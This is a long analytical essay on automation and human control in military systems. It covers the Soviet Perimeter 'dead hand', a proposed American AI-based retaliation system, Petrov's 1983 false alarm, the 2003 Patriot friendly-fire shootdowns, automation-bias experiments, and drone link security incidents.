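West Hawaii Today (2012) credits Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, with perfecting the system, which it calls "partially automatic" and which had run into trouble before he took over. The Soviet Union put it on combat duty in 1985. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describe parts of the process. Together with Yarynich's own published account, they give this sequence:

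1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system. Until then, nothing the sensors detect can lead to a launch.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find signs of an attack, the system checks whether it still has a link to the war room of the General Staff, the military high command. If it does, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system assumes that someone with authority is still alive, and shuts down.
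4. If the link is dead, the system transfers authority to launch to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

The system therefore determines whether the conditions for retaliation are met, and the duty officers decide whether to retaliate. On Sharkey's scale, this resembles a human approving a machine's proposal. The officers would have little information beyond the system's output. IEEE Spectrum suggests that the person on duty might be a senior minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old just out of the military academy.

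Requiring several conditions makes an accidental launch much less likely. Suppose that in a given crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting explosions, and the links to Moscow have a 1 in 100 chance of failing completely. If the two faults are independent, they will coincide in 1 crisis in 100,000. But a single event could meet both conditions. If one nuclear weapon exploded accidentally near Moscow, the sensors would correctly report it, and the explosion might also destroy the links. The officers would then have to work out from inside a bunker that nobody had attacked them.

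Command rockets solve the problem of the broken link by replacing it. Radio masts and cables might not survive an attack, but a rocket from a hardened silo can carry a transmitter high above the damage. Height matters, because the missiles must be in the transmitter's line of sight. A signal from height *h* reaches the ground out to a distance of roughly

√(2 × radius of the Earth × *h*)

Beudot puts the rockets' height at thirty miles (about 48 km), from which their signals would reach about 780 km. Soviet missile bases were spread across several thousand kilometres, so rockets at that height would have had to fly over the bases one after another. From 1,000 km up, a single rocket's signal could reach bases about 3,400 km away in every direction, so the rockets probably flew much higher than Beudot says.

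The United States also had rockets of this kind from the 1960s until 1991, but used them only as an emergency radio. Commanders had to supply the order and crews had to launch the rockets, and no sensor network passed authority to anyone.

### What is known about Perimeter

The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but rejected it in favour of one with people in the bunker. Yarynich also said that the final design kept people there. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Nicholas Thompson likewise wrote in Wired in 2009 that a human would make the last decision. In all these accounts, the leadership had to activate Perimeter first, and the system combined sensors with a check on communications but could not launch the missiles by itself.

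Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yarynich was in a position to know, and his account is consistent with what other Soviet veterans have said, but nobody outside Russia has inspected the system.

For Perimeter, Beudot describes three duty officers in a bunker beneath the Urals, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, following Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button. The number matters because three people can argue with one another about whether to launch. It matters all the more because Beudot says the silos would have opened even if their crews were dead, so nobody further down the chain could have refused. On a British submarine, by contrast, a launch needs the cooperation of several people who have all had time to think.

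The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even though a threat of automatic revenge can deter only an enemy who has heard of it. The system became public knowledge in the West only in 1993, when Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, wrote about it. Thompson's Soviet sources explained the secrecy by saying that the system was meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar has a few minutes to launch or risk losing everything. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can activate Perimeter and wait to see whether the warning is real.

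This is a good argument, and it is consistent with Perimeter's secrecy. But it depends on Soviet leaders trusting the system enough to wait, and there is no record of a Soviet leader doing so in a crisis. The system could also have tempted leaders to activate it early, which would have removed one of the safeguards against a mistaken launch until the crisis ended.

Perimeter's present state is uncertain. IEEE Spectrum reported in a headline that it was "supposedly" still active and receiving upgrades. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same forces, said that it was working and had even improved, but that few missiles might be left for it to launch after an American first strike. Russian officers have an interest in saying that the system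 works whether or not it does. These statements don't show whether the sensors still work, who staffs the bunker, or how much of the original sequence remains.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider a system of its own. They argued that presidents have less and less time to respond to an attack. In their account, the American command system was designed for missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave enough warning, but hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and weaponised artificial intelligence could now leave too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order.

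They concluded that the country might need a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose among responses decided in advance, and direct the forces faster than a president could. To the objection that this would hand the decision to a machine, they reply that people would make the decision beforehand. On this view, the president controls retaliation as a commander controls an autonomous weapon, through limits set before launch.

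Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button and called it eerily similar to the Soviet system. In one respect the proposal went further than Perimeter, which left the final decision to people in a bunker. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied in the same magazine that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Later that September Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and was eager to expand the armed forces' use of the technology, said that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use it.

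The main objections are that a false alarm could trigger a launch and that a mistaken launch cannot be corrected. False alarms are a serious problem even for a good warning system, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and the warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. Over a thousand years there would be about one real attack and a hundred false alarms, so if the system launched at every convincing alarm, about 99% of its launches would be mistaken. If false alarms were ten times rarer, about ten launches out of eleven would still be mistaken.

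Wrongly dismissing a real warning is also a terrible mistake, but it does not necessarily prevent retaliation. The United States keeps most of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines, which could still respond after an attack. But nobody can call back a ballistic missile launched by mistake.

A designer could reduce false alarms by making the machine wait for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did. But it would then no longer solve the problem Lowther and McGiffin describe, which is the lack of time before the missiles land. A machine that waits would only need to survive the attack, and submarines can already do that with people in charge. Lowther and McGiffin's case is strongest for an attack that kills everyone entitled to order retaliation before they can do so, but even then sealed orders or pre-delegation would keep a human in the decision.

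### The false alarm of September 1983

A Soviet false alarm shows the difference between these designs. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Relations between the two countries were unusually bad because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month.

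Petrov's job was to report what the system showed, not to launch anything. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He later admitted he had not been sure. Investigators traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite had misidentified as rocket flames.

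An automatic system that launched on the satellites' warning would have started a nuclear war that night. A system designed to wait for radar confirmation, or to ignore attacks by fewer than fifty missiles, might not have. But ignoring small attacks would have let an enemy open with a few missiles aimed at Moscow, and waiting for radar uses up minutes, because ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Petrov also drew on his suspicion that the warning system itself did not work, a kind of judgment that designers rarely program into a machine.

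Perimeter was not yet on duty during Petrov's false alarm in 1983, but the alarm would not have triggered it, because no nuclear weapon had exploded and the links to the General Staff were working. If Soviet leaders had trusted such a system, it could have made it easier for them to ignore the satellite warning. A British submarine commander would not have opened the prime minister's letter either, because that arrangement also responds to actual destruction, and the satellites had only warned that it was coming.

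The Petrov incident is weaker evidence for the value of human judgement than popular accounts suggest. Petrov's superiors might have discounted a warning of five missiles without his advice, and another officer might have passed it on as genuine. The incident does show how much depends on giving the duty officer time to doubt a warning, and on not treating a computer's confidence rating as proof.

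### Commitments to keep the decision human

At the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review that October promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions.

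When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover the actions that inform that decision. A government could comply with it while a machine assessed the warning, ranked the options and left a president four minutes to choose one. The three-power wording does cover this earlier stage, where the 1983 system went wrong, but "human involvement" could describe an officer who passes on whatever the screen displays.

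Perimeter would arguably meet the Biden–Xi standard, since duty officers made the final decision, and so would the letters of last resort. Lowther and McGiffin's system is harder to classify, because its defenders could argue that a president had already made the decision. None of these commitments specifies how far in advance a human may decide. They are also political statements rather than treaties, and an inspector would find it very hard to confirm from outside whether a person or a program carries out a given step.

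Russia took part in neither statement. The best-known recent Russian comment on the subject was a threat made in July 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump of the danger of the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel. Trump said he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move.

The United States may turn its own commitment into binding law. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared as policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 act on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of autonomy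 and artificial intelligence for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

The clause would rule out the 2019 proposal on most readings, though a lawyer might again argue that the decision came earlier. It does not cover warning systems, and the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban artificial intelligence from nuclear targeting. Software could therefore still influence what a president believes is happening and which targets are on his list.

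The bill has struggled in Congress for reasons unrelated to the nuclear clause. On 14 July a Senate motion to open debate received 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version later that month by 216 to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) attributes the Senate's delay to Democratic objections to the level of spending and the conflict with Iran. Staff began reconciling the two versions in September anyway. Legal 500 does not list the nuclear clause among the major disputes, which is a mildly hopeful sign for its supporters.

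By early December, negotiators expected to release a final text within days, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed it. In the autumn, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee had said he was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. The ban remains a proposal until Trump signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

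## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. Soldiers were supervising the weapon both times. In the first shootdown, an American battery crew in Kuwait saw an enemy missile on their screen, flying straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire and no second source to consult. They fired, and destroyed a British Tornado. Stanislav Petrov did have a second source in 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely reported American missiles. He knew that the ground radars had detected nothing. The second Patriot shootdown, on 2 April 2003, destroyed an American F/A-18.

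### From detection to launch

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar detects and tracks an object, and the computer classifies it, largely by its flight path, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so would hit the battery itself. The next step, identification, establishes whose object it is. If the object appears hostile and the rules allow firing, the battery launches a missile.

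Identification relies heavily on a radio system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The battery sends a challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. In the encrypted version, Mode 4, only a transponder with the right key can answer correctly, so a valid reply authenticates the aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that a target is hostile, because an enemy missile and a friendly jet with a broken transponder both fail to answer.

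John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant for use at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning it handles ambiguous cases badly. Automatic mode also gives operators few ways to influence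 an engagement other than stopping it.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because crews could not manage a ballistic missile engagement by hand in the time available. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away confident in the system and then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him he had predicted everything that happened.

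### The loss of the Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. The pilot had just begun his descent and was about 5.5 km up. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery challenged the track by IFF and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, both named in the ministry's *Operations in Iraq*.

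The inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types of missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its own airfield met them. The inquiry thought the programmers should have based them on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The fault removed the aircraft's main protection, and the Patriot computer also treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

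Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The inquiry listed this as a contributory factor. It may have mattered less than the other factors, because a transponder without power would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because, according to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, but the inquiry found that they were fully trained and that their training had focused on generic threats and neglected false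 alarms.

According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, the inquiry took 12 months, partly because the British had difficulty getting American technical data in a format their systems could use.

### What the missing link took away

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine attacked by itself. The ministry says the crew decided to fire, but does not give the operating mode.

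The battery could still shoot despite the poor link, because the self-defence rule was a form of pre-delegation. But without the data link, the crew had to supervise the computer using only what it showed them, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The poor connection may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

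Unlike a nuclear code lock, Patriot's rules left the weapon usable when contact failed, because otherwise an enemy could disable a battery by jamming its radio and then destroy it. But the same rules applied whether or not the crew had information from outside the battery. Commanders could have required more evidence before an isolated battery fired, or moved the route for returning aircraft away from it. According to the inquiry, the procedures that set the route did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

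The Tornado's crew also had no second source of information on whether their IFF was working. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.

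### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

| Setting | What starts an attack | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator authorises it | The battery holds fire |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The computer finds a valid target | The battery fires |
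| Automatic, launchers on standby | Someone returns a launcher to ready while the computer has a valid target | The battery holds fire |

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

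The weapon was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker in the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. No ballistic missile was present, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The Register names the pilot as Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

This time the command link delivered a genuine order to the right units unaltered, so encryption and authentication would not have helped. The fault was that a single control both prepared a launcher and released its fire, depending on a setting the director did not have in mind. A separate command to fire would have given the director the second look that commanders wanted.

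An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley argues that this was unfair because the board judged with hindsight. An abort control is useful only to someone who has a reason to question the target, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. The controllers had a wider view, but a battery now needed a working link to them to defend anything. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

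The Army also added checks to the decisions made before a launch. It included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and Hawley thought it was still too short for such a complex job.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. It also described a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire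 Deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft before the attack.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. With a ratio like that, even a very rare error matters. The two aircraft that Patriot shot down amount to one in about 20,000 sorties, but to two of its 11 engagements:

friendly aircraft engaged ÷ all engagements = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

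If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share of mistakes would have been about 0.2%. A crew could reasonably trust a hostile classification much more during such an attack than in the actual war.

The ratio also means that a silent transponder should have counted as only weak evidence of a missile. If one friendly flight in a hundred had a transponder that wasn't working, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights in the war, or about 45 for each of the nine missiles. The flight path still helps to distinguish aircraft from missiles, but only if the criteria are narrow enough to exclude most descending aircraft.

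The board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Training exercises had repeatedly shown the same weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also warned against assuming that air-defence systems routinely share and compare what they detect. The links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's did not exist, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Better radios for the battery in Kuwait would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

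The board's other criticism was that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq. It recommended more operator involvement and control, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Whose trust was misplaced

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow bad advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. Firing at the Tornado looks like an error of commission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement.

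The evidence points mostly to a fault in the Army, though the label suggests one in the operators. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes a review by the Army Research Laboratory, which found that the crews had done what they were trained to do and what their commanders encouraged. The soldiers had little basis for estimating how often the computer was wrong, but the Army had more evidence from the near misses of 1991 and from later operational tests that produced some of the same kinds of incident.

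Procurement also played a part. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that military software projects usually ask for operators' views too late to change the basic design. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding's theory also covers Patriot's failure to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A timing error that grew while the computer ran had spoiled Patriot's tracking. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

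Training and procedures can change how people use much the same technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships. Better displays can also help, but Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that screens explaining an AI's reasoning add complexity and can weaken control.

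### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use a machine's advice in a task similar to the Patriot crew's. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per round.

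In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

People's willingness to switch after AI advice rose and then fell with their background in AI, measured by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability of switching was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. People who had done well in practice also switched less often.

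The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because switching includes sensible corrections as well as mistakes. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The estimates for people with the most background also depend on few participants, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

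*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that separates good AI advice from bad. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

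The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the public's 52%, although the statistical adjustment suggests that this was not the main reason for the difference.

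Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44% of them with AI advice, so there were about 519 easier rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. They therefore seem to have counted rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

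The result most relevant to Patriot may be that the cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Patriot's operators had also been told that their system was reliable. People who adjust their trust to the evidence can still go wrong if their superiors give them misleading evidence.

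A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". None of these experiments reproduces that boredom, because participants knew that a decision was coming every few seconds. Their mistakes also put no lives at risk.

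In surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow (2024) and by Lushenko alone (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, American military respondents seemed open to AI but conservative about its proper use and oversight. But a soldier who favours careful oversight may still lack the means to provide it in a control station.

### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of automatic engagement reply that if an enemy launches many missiles at once to overwhelm a defence, a crew that has to authorise each shot will be too slow to stop some of them. Even an operator who only needs to step in to veto a shot may have little more than a second per missile, as in the earlier example of a ship under attack. Hawley, one of Patriot's sternest critics, accepts that people cannot directly control each step of a ballistic missile engagement. The Defense Science Board also thought that heavy attacks required a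 largely automatic design.

This is a strong argument for having an automatic mode, but it does not excuse either shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced one apparent missile and had about a minute to respond. A single false track led to the F/A-18 shootdown, at a battalion whose commanders had already decided they had time for a second look. Both incidents happened while many friendly aircraft were flying, during a war in which Iraq fired few missiles.

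Crews could limit automatic mode to heavy attacks and to ballistic missiles, whose flight paths are the least like an aircraft's. But a battery in automatic mode for ballistic missiles shot down the F/A-18, because of a radar fault and because an officer lost track of the mode. Switching modes as an attack develops would create more chances for such confusion. Someone would also have to recognise a heavy attack early enough to switch, probably from the same radar picture.

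Before an attack, commanders can keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries, programmers can match the classification criteria to the enemy's actual weapons, and aircrews can test their transponders after take-off. These precautions take none of the operator's time during the attack, and they would have helped the Tornado more than a few extra seconds at the screen. American policy on autonomous weapons makes an exception for some defensive systems that people supervise, so it relies heavily on that supervision. Hawley came to doubt that supervision was that reliable. He wrote that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be.

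## The Predator video feeds, the captured RQ-170 and secure drone links

A Patriot crew works near its launchers and still has its own radar if it loses contact with headquarters, but the pilot of a large military drone may be on another continent and knows only what arrives by radio. That traffic runs over several channels, and one can fail while the others keep working. In 2009 it emerged that fighters in Iraq had been recording video from American Predator drones, though they never controlled the aircraft. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 drone largely intact, and claimed to have captured it by forging the satellite signals it used for navigation.

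| Channel | What it carries | What happened | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video downlink | Pictures from the drone to its operator and to troops | Fighters in Iraq recorded it | Encryption, plus authentication against altered pictures |
| Command uplink | Orders to steer, aim and fire | No known intrusion in Iraq; Iran claimed to have cut it in 2011 | Authentication, and radio design that resists jamming |
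| Satellite navigation | Timing signals from which the drone works out its position | Iran claimed to have forged it in 2011 | Encrypted military signals, and comparison with other sensors |

### Video that outsiders could record

Pilots in the United States flew the Predators over Iraq, and the drones sent their video back by satellite. Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) excerpts a Wall Street Journal report of 17 December 2009 that militants had captured this video with a $26 program called SkyGrabber. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *SkyGrabber*, the program's makers meant it for picking up music and videos that other people were downloading.

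A satellite sends its signal down over a wide region, and the sender cannot tell who is receiving it, whereas an operator can at least notice jamming. American forces learned that their drone video was being intercepted only in late 2008, when they caught a Shiite militant with recordings on his laptop. In July 2009 they found more on other laptops, including "days and days and hours and hours of proof", according to the Journal, as quoted in Isegoria's *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009).

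Recording the video did not let the militants send anything to the drone. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that nobody had broken into a military communications system, and that they had evidence of interception in Iraq but not in Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* criticised the Journal's headline for making people imagine fighters commandeering the aircraft and their Hellfire missiles. The interception was still serious, because a man who recognises his own street on the screen knows to leave, and someone with many hours of recordings can work out what the Americans look for.

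An open video channel may also lack authentication, which would let an attacker alter the video as well as watch it. The Journal reported a day later that officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had discussed in 2004 whether Russia or China might intercept drone video and doctor it. Doctored video could mislead even an operator who deliberates carefully over each target, as Sharkey wants. There is no sign that anyone altered the video in Iraq.

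An unnamed defence official said on the day of the first story that the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that only the links in key areas had been encrypted so far. Their account was nearer the truth, judging by Wired's report in October 2012 that 30 to 50% of Predators and the larger Reapers were using fully encrypted transmissions.

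### Why encryption came late

The American government had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed local adversaries would not know how to exploit it, according to The Daily Beast's summary of the Journal's story (2009). That assumption was already doubtful in 2002, when a British satellite enthusiast told reporters he could watch American surveillance flights over the Balkans with ordinary equipment.

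Current and former officials told the Journal that the video was unencrypted because encryption would have delayed fielding the Predator, raised its price, and made it harder to share urgent pictures within the American forces and with allies. Encryption delays the signal itself by perhaps a few milliseconds, while the trip up to a geostationary satellite and back down takes about a quarter of a second.

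Sharing the video was the hardest of these problems to solve. A command link can work with one sender and one receiver, so only two devices need the key. Video is more useful when more people can watch it, and troops on the ground carried receivers that picked it up directly from the drone. Each of those receivers needs the current key to show encrypted video, and so does each ally's receiver. *Hacking Military Video Surveillance Feeds* (2009), published by the surveillance-camera trade publication IPVM, also suggests that the feeds were left unencrypted because of operational and logistical difficulties rather than simple incompetence.

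Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 drones and 2,000 receivers share a key that changes every month. Technicians must then load 25,200 keys a year. If 1% of the loads go wrong, 21 devices a month cannot send or receive video, and one of them may belong to a patrol under fire. Changing the key less often would reduce these failures but let an enemy who captured a receiver watch for longer, so the always/never dilemma applies to video feeds as well as bombs.

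In the 1990s, fielding an unarmed surveillance drone quickly with unencrypted video was probably sensible. The case for waiting to encrypt the video was much weaker by 2004, because the Predator carried missiles, its video was guiding attacks, and officers had discussed the danger.

### What happened to the RQ-170

The RQ-170 Sentinel is an unarmed stealth drone that the CIA was using for surveillance. Iran announced on 4 December 2011 that it had one. Dark Reading's *Iran Hacked GPS Signals To Capture U.S. Drone* puts the capture near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran.

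Iran's detailed claim about how it captured the RQ-170 comes from one anonymous engineer, whom Scott Peterson and Payam Faramarzi interviewed for the Christian Science Monitor. The engineer said that Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications and then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. Iranian media had at first reported that Iran's forces shot the drone down.

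American officials denied that weapons or technology had brought down the RQ-170, and one called the claim "ludicrous", according to Fox News. Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reported that the military blamed a malfunction. The American account had also shifted. The first official statement said that operators had lost control of a drone over western Afghanistan, which does not explain why it was so far inside Iran.

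Outside experts mostly doubted the engineer's account but did not rule it out. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, did not believe it. The specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the beast* questioned whether Iran could overcome the technical hurdles, though none was impossible. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) quotes Wired's verdict that spoofing was plausible but much harder than Iran implied.

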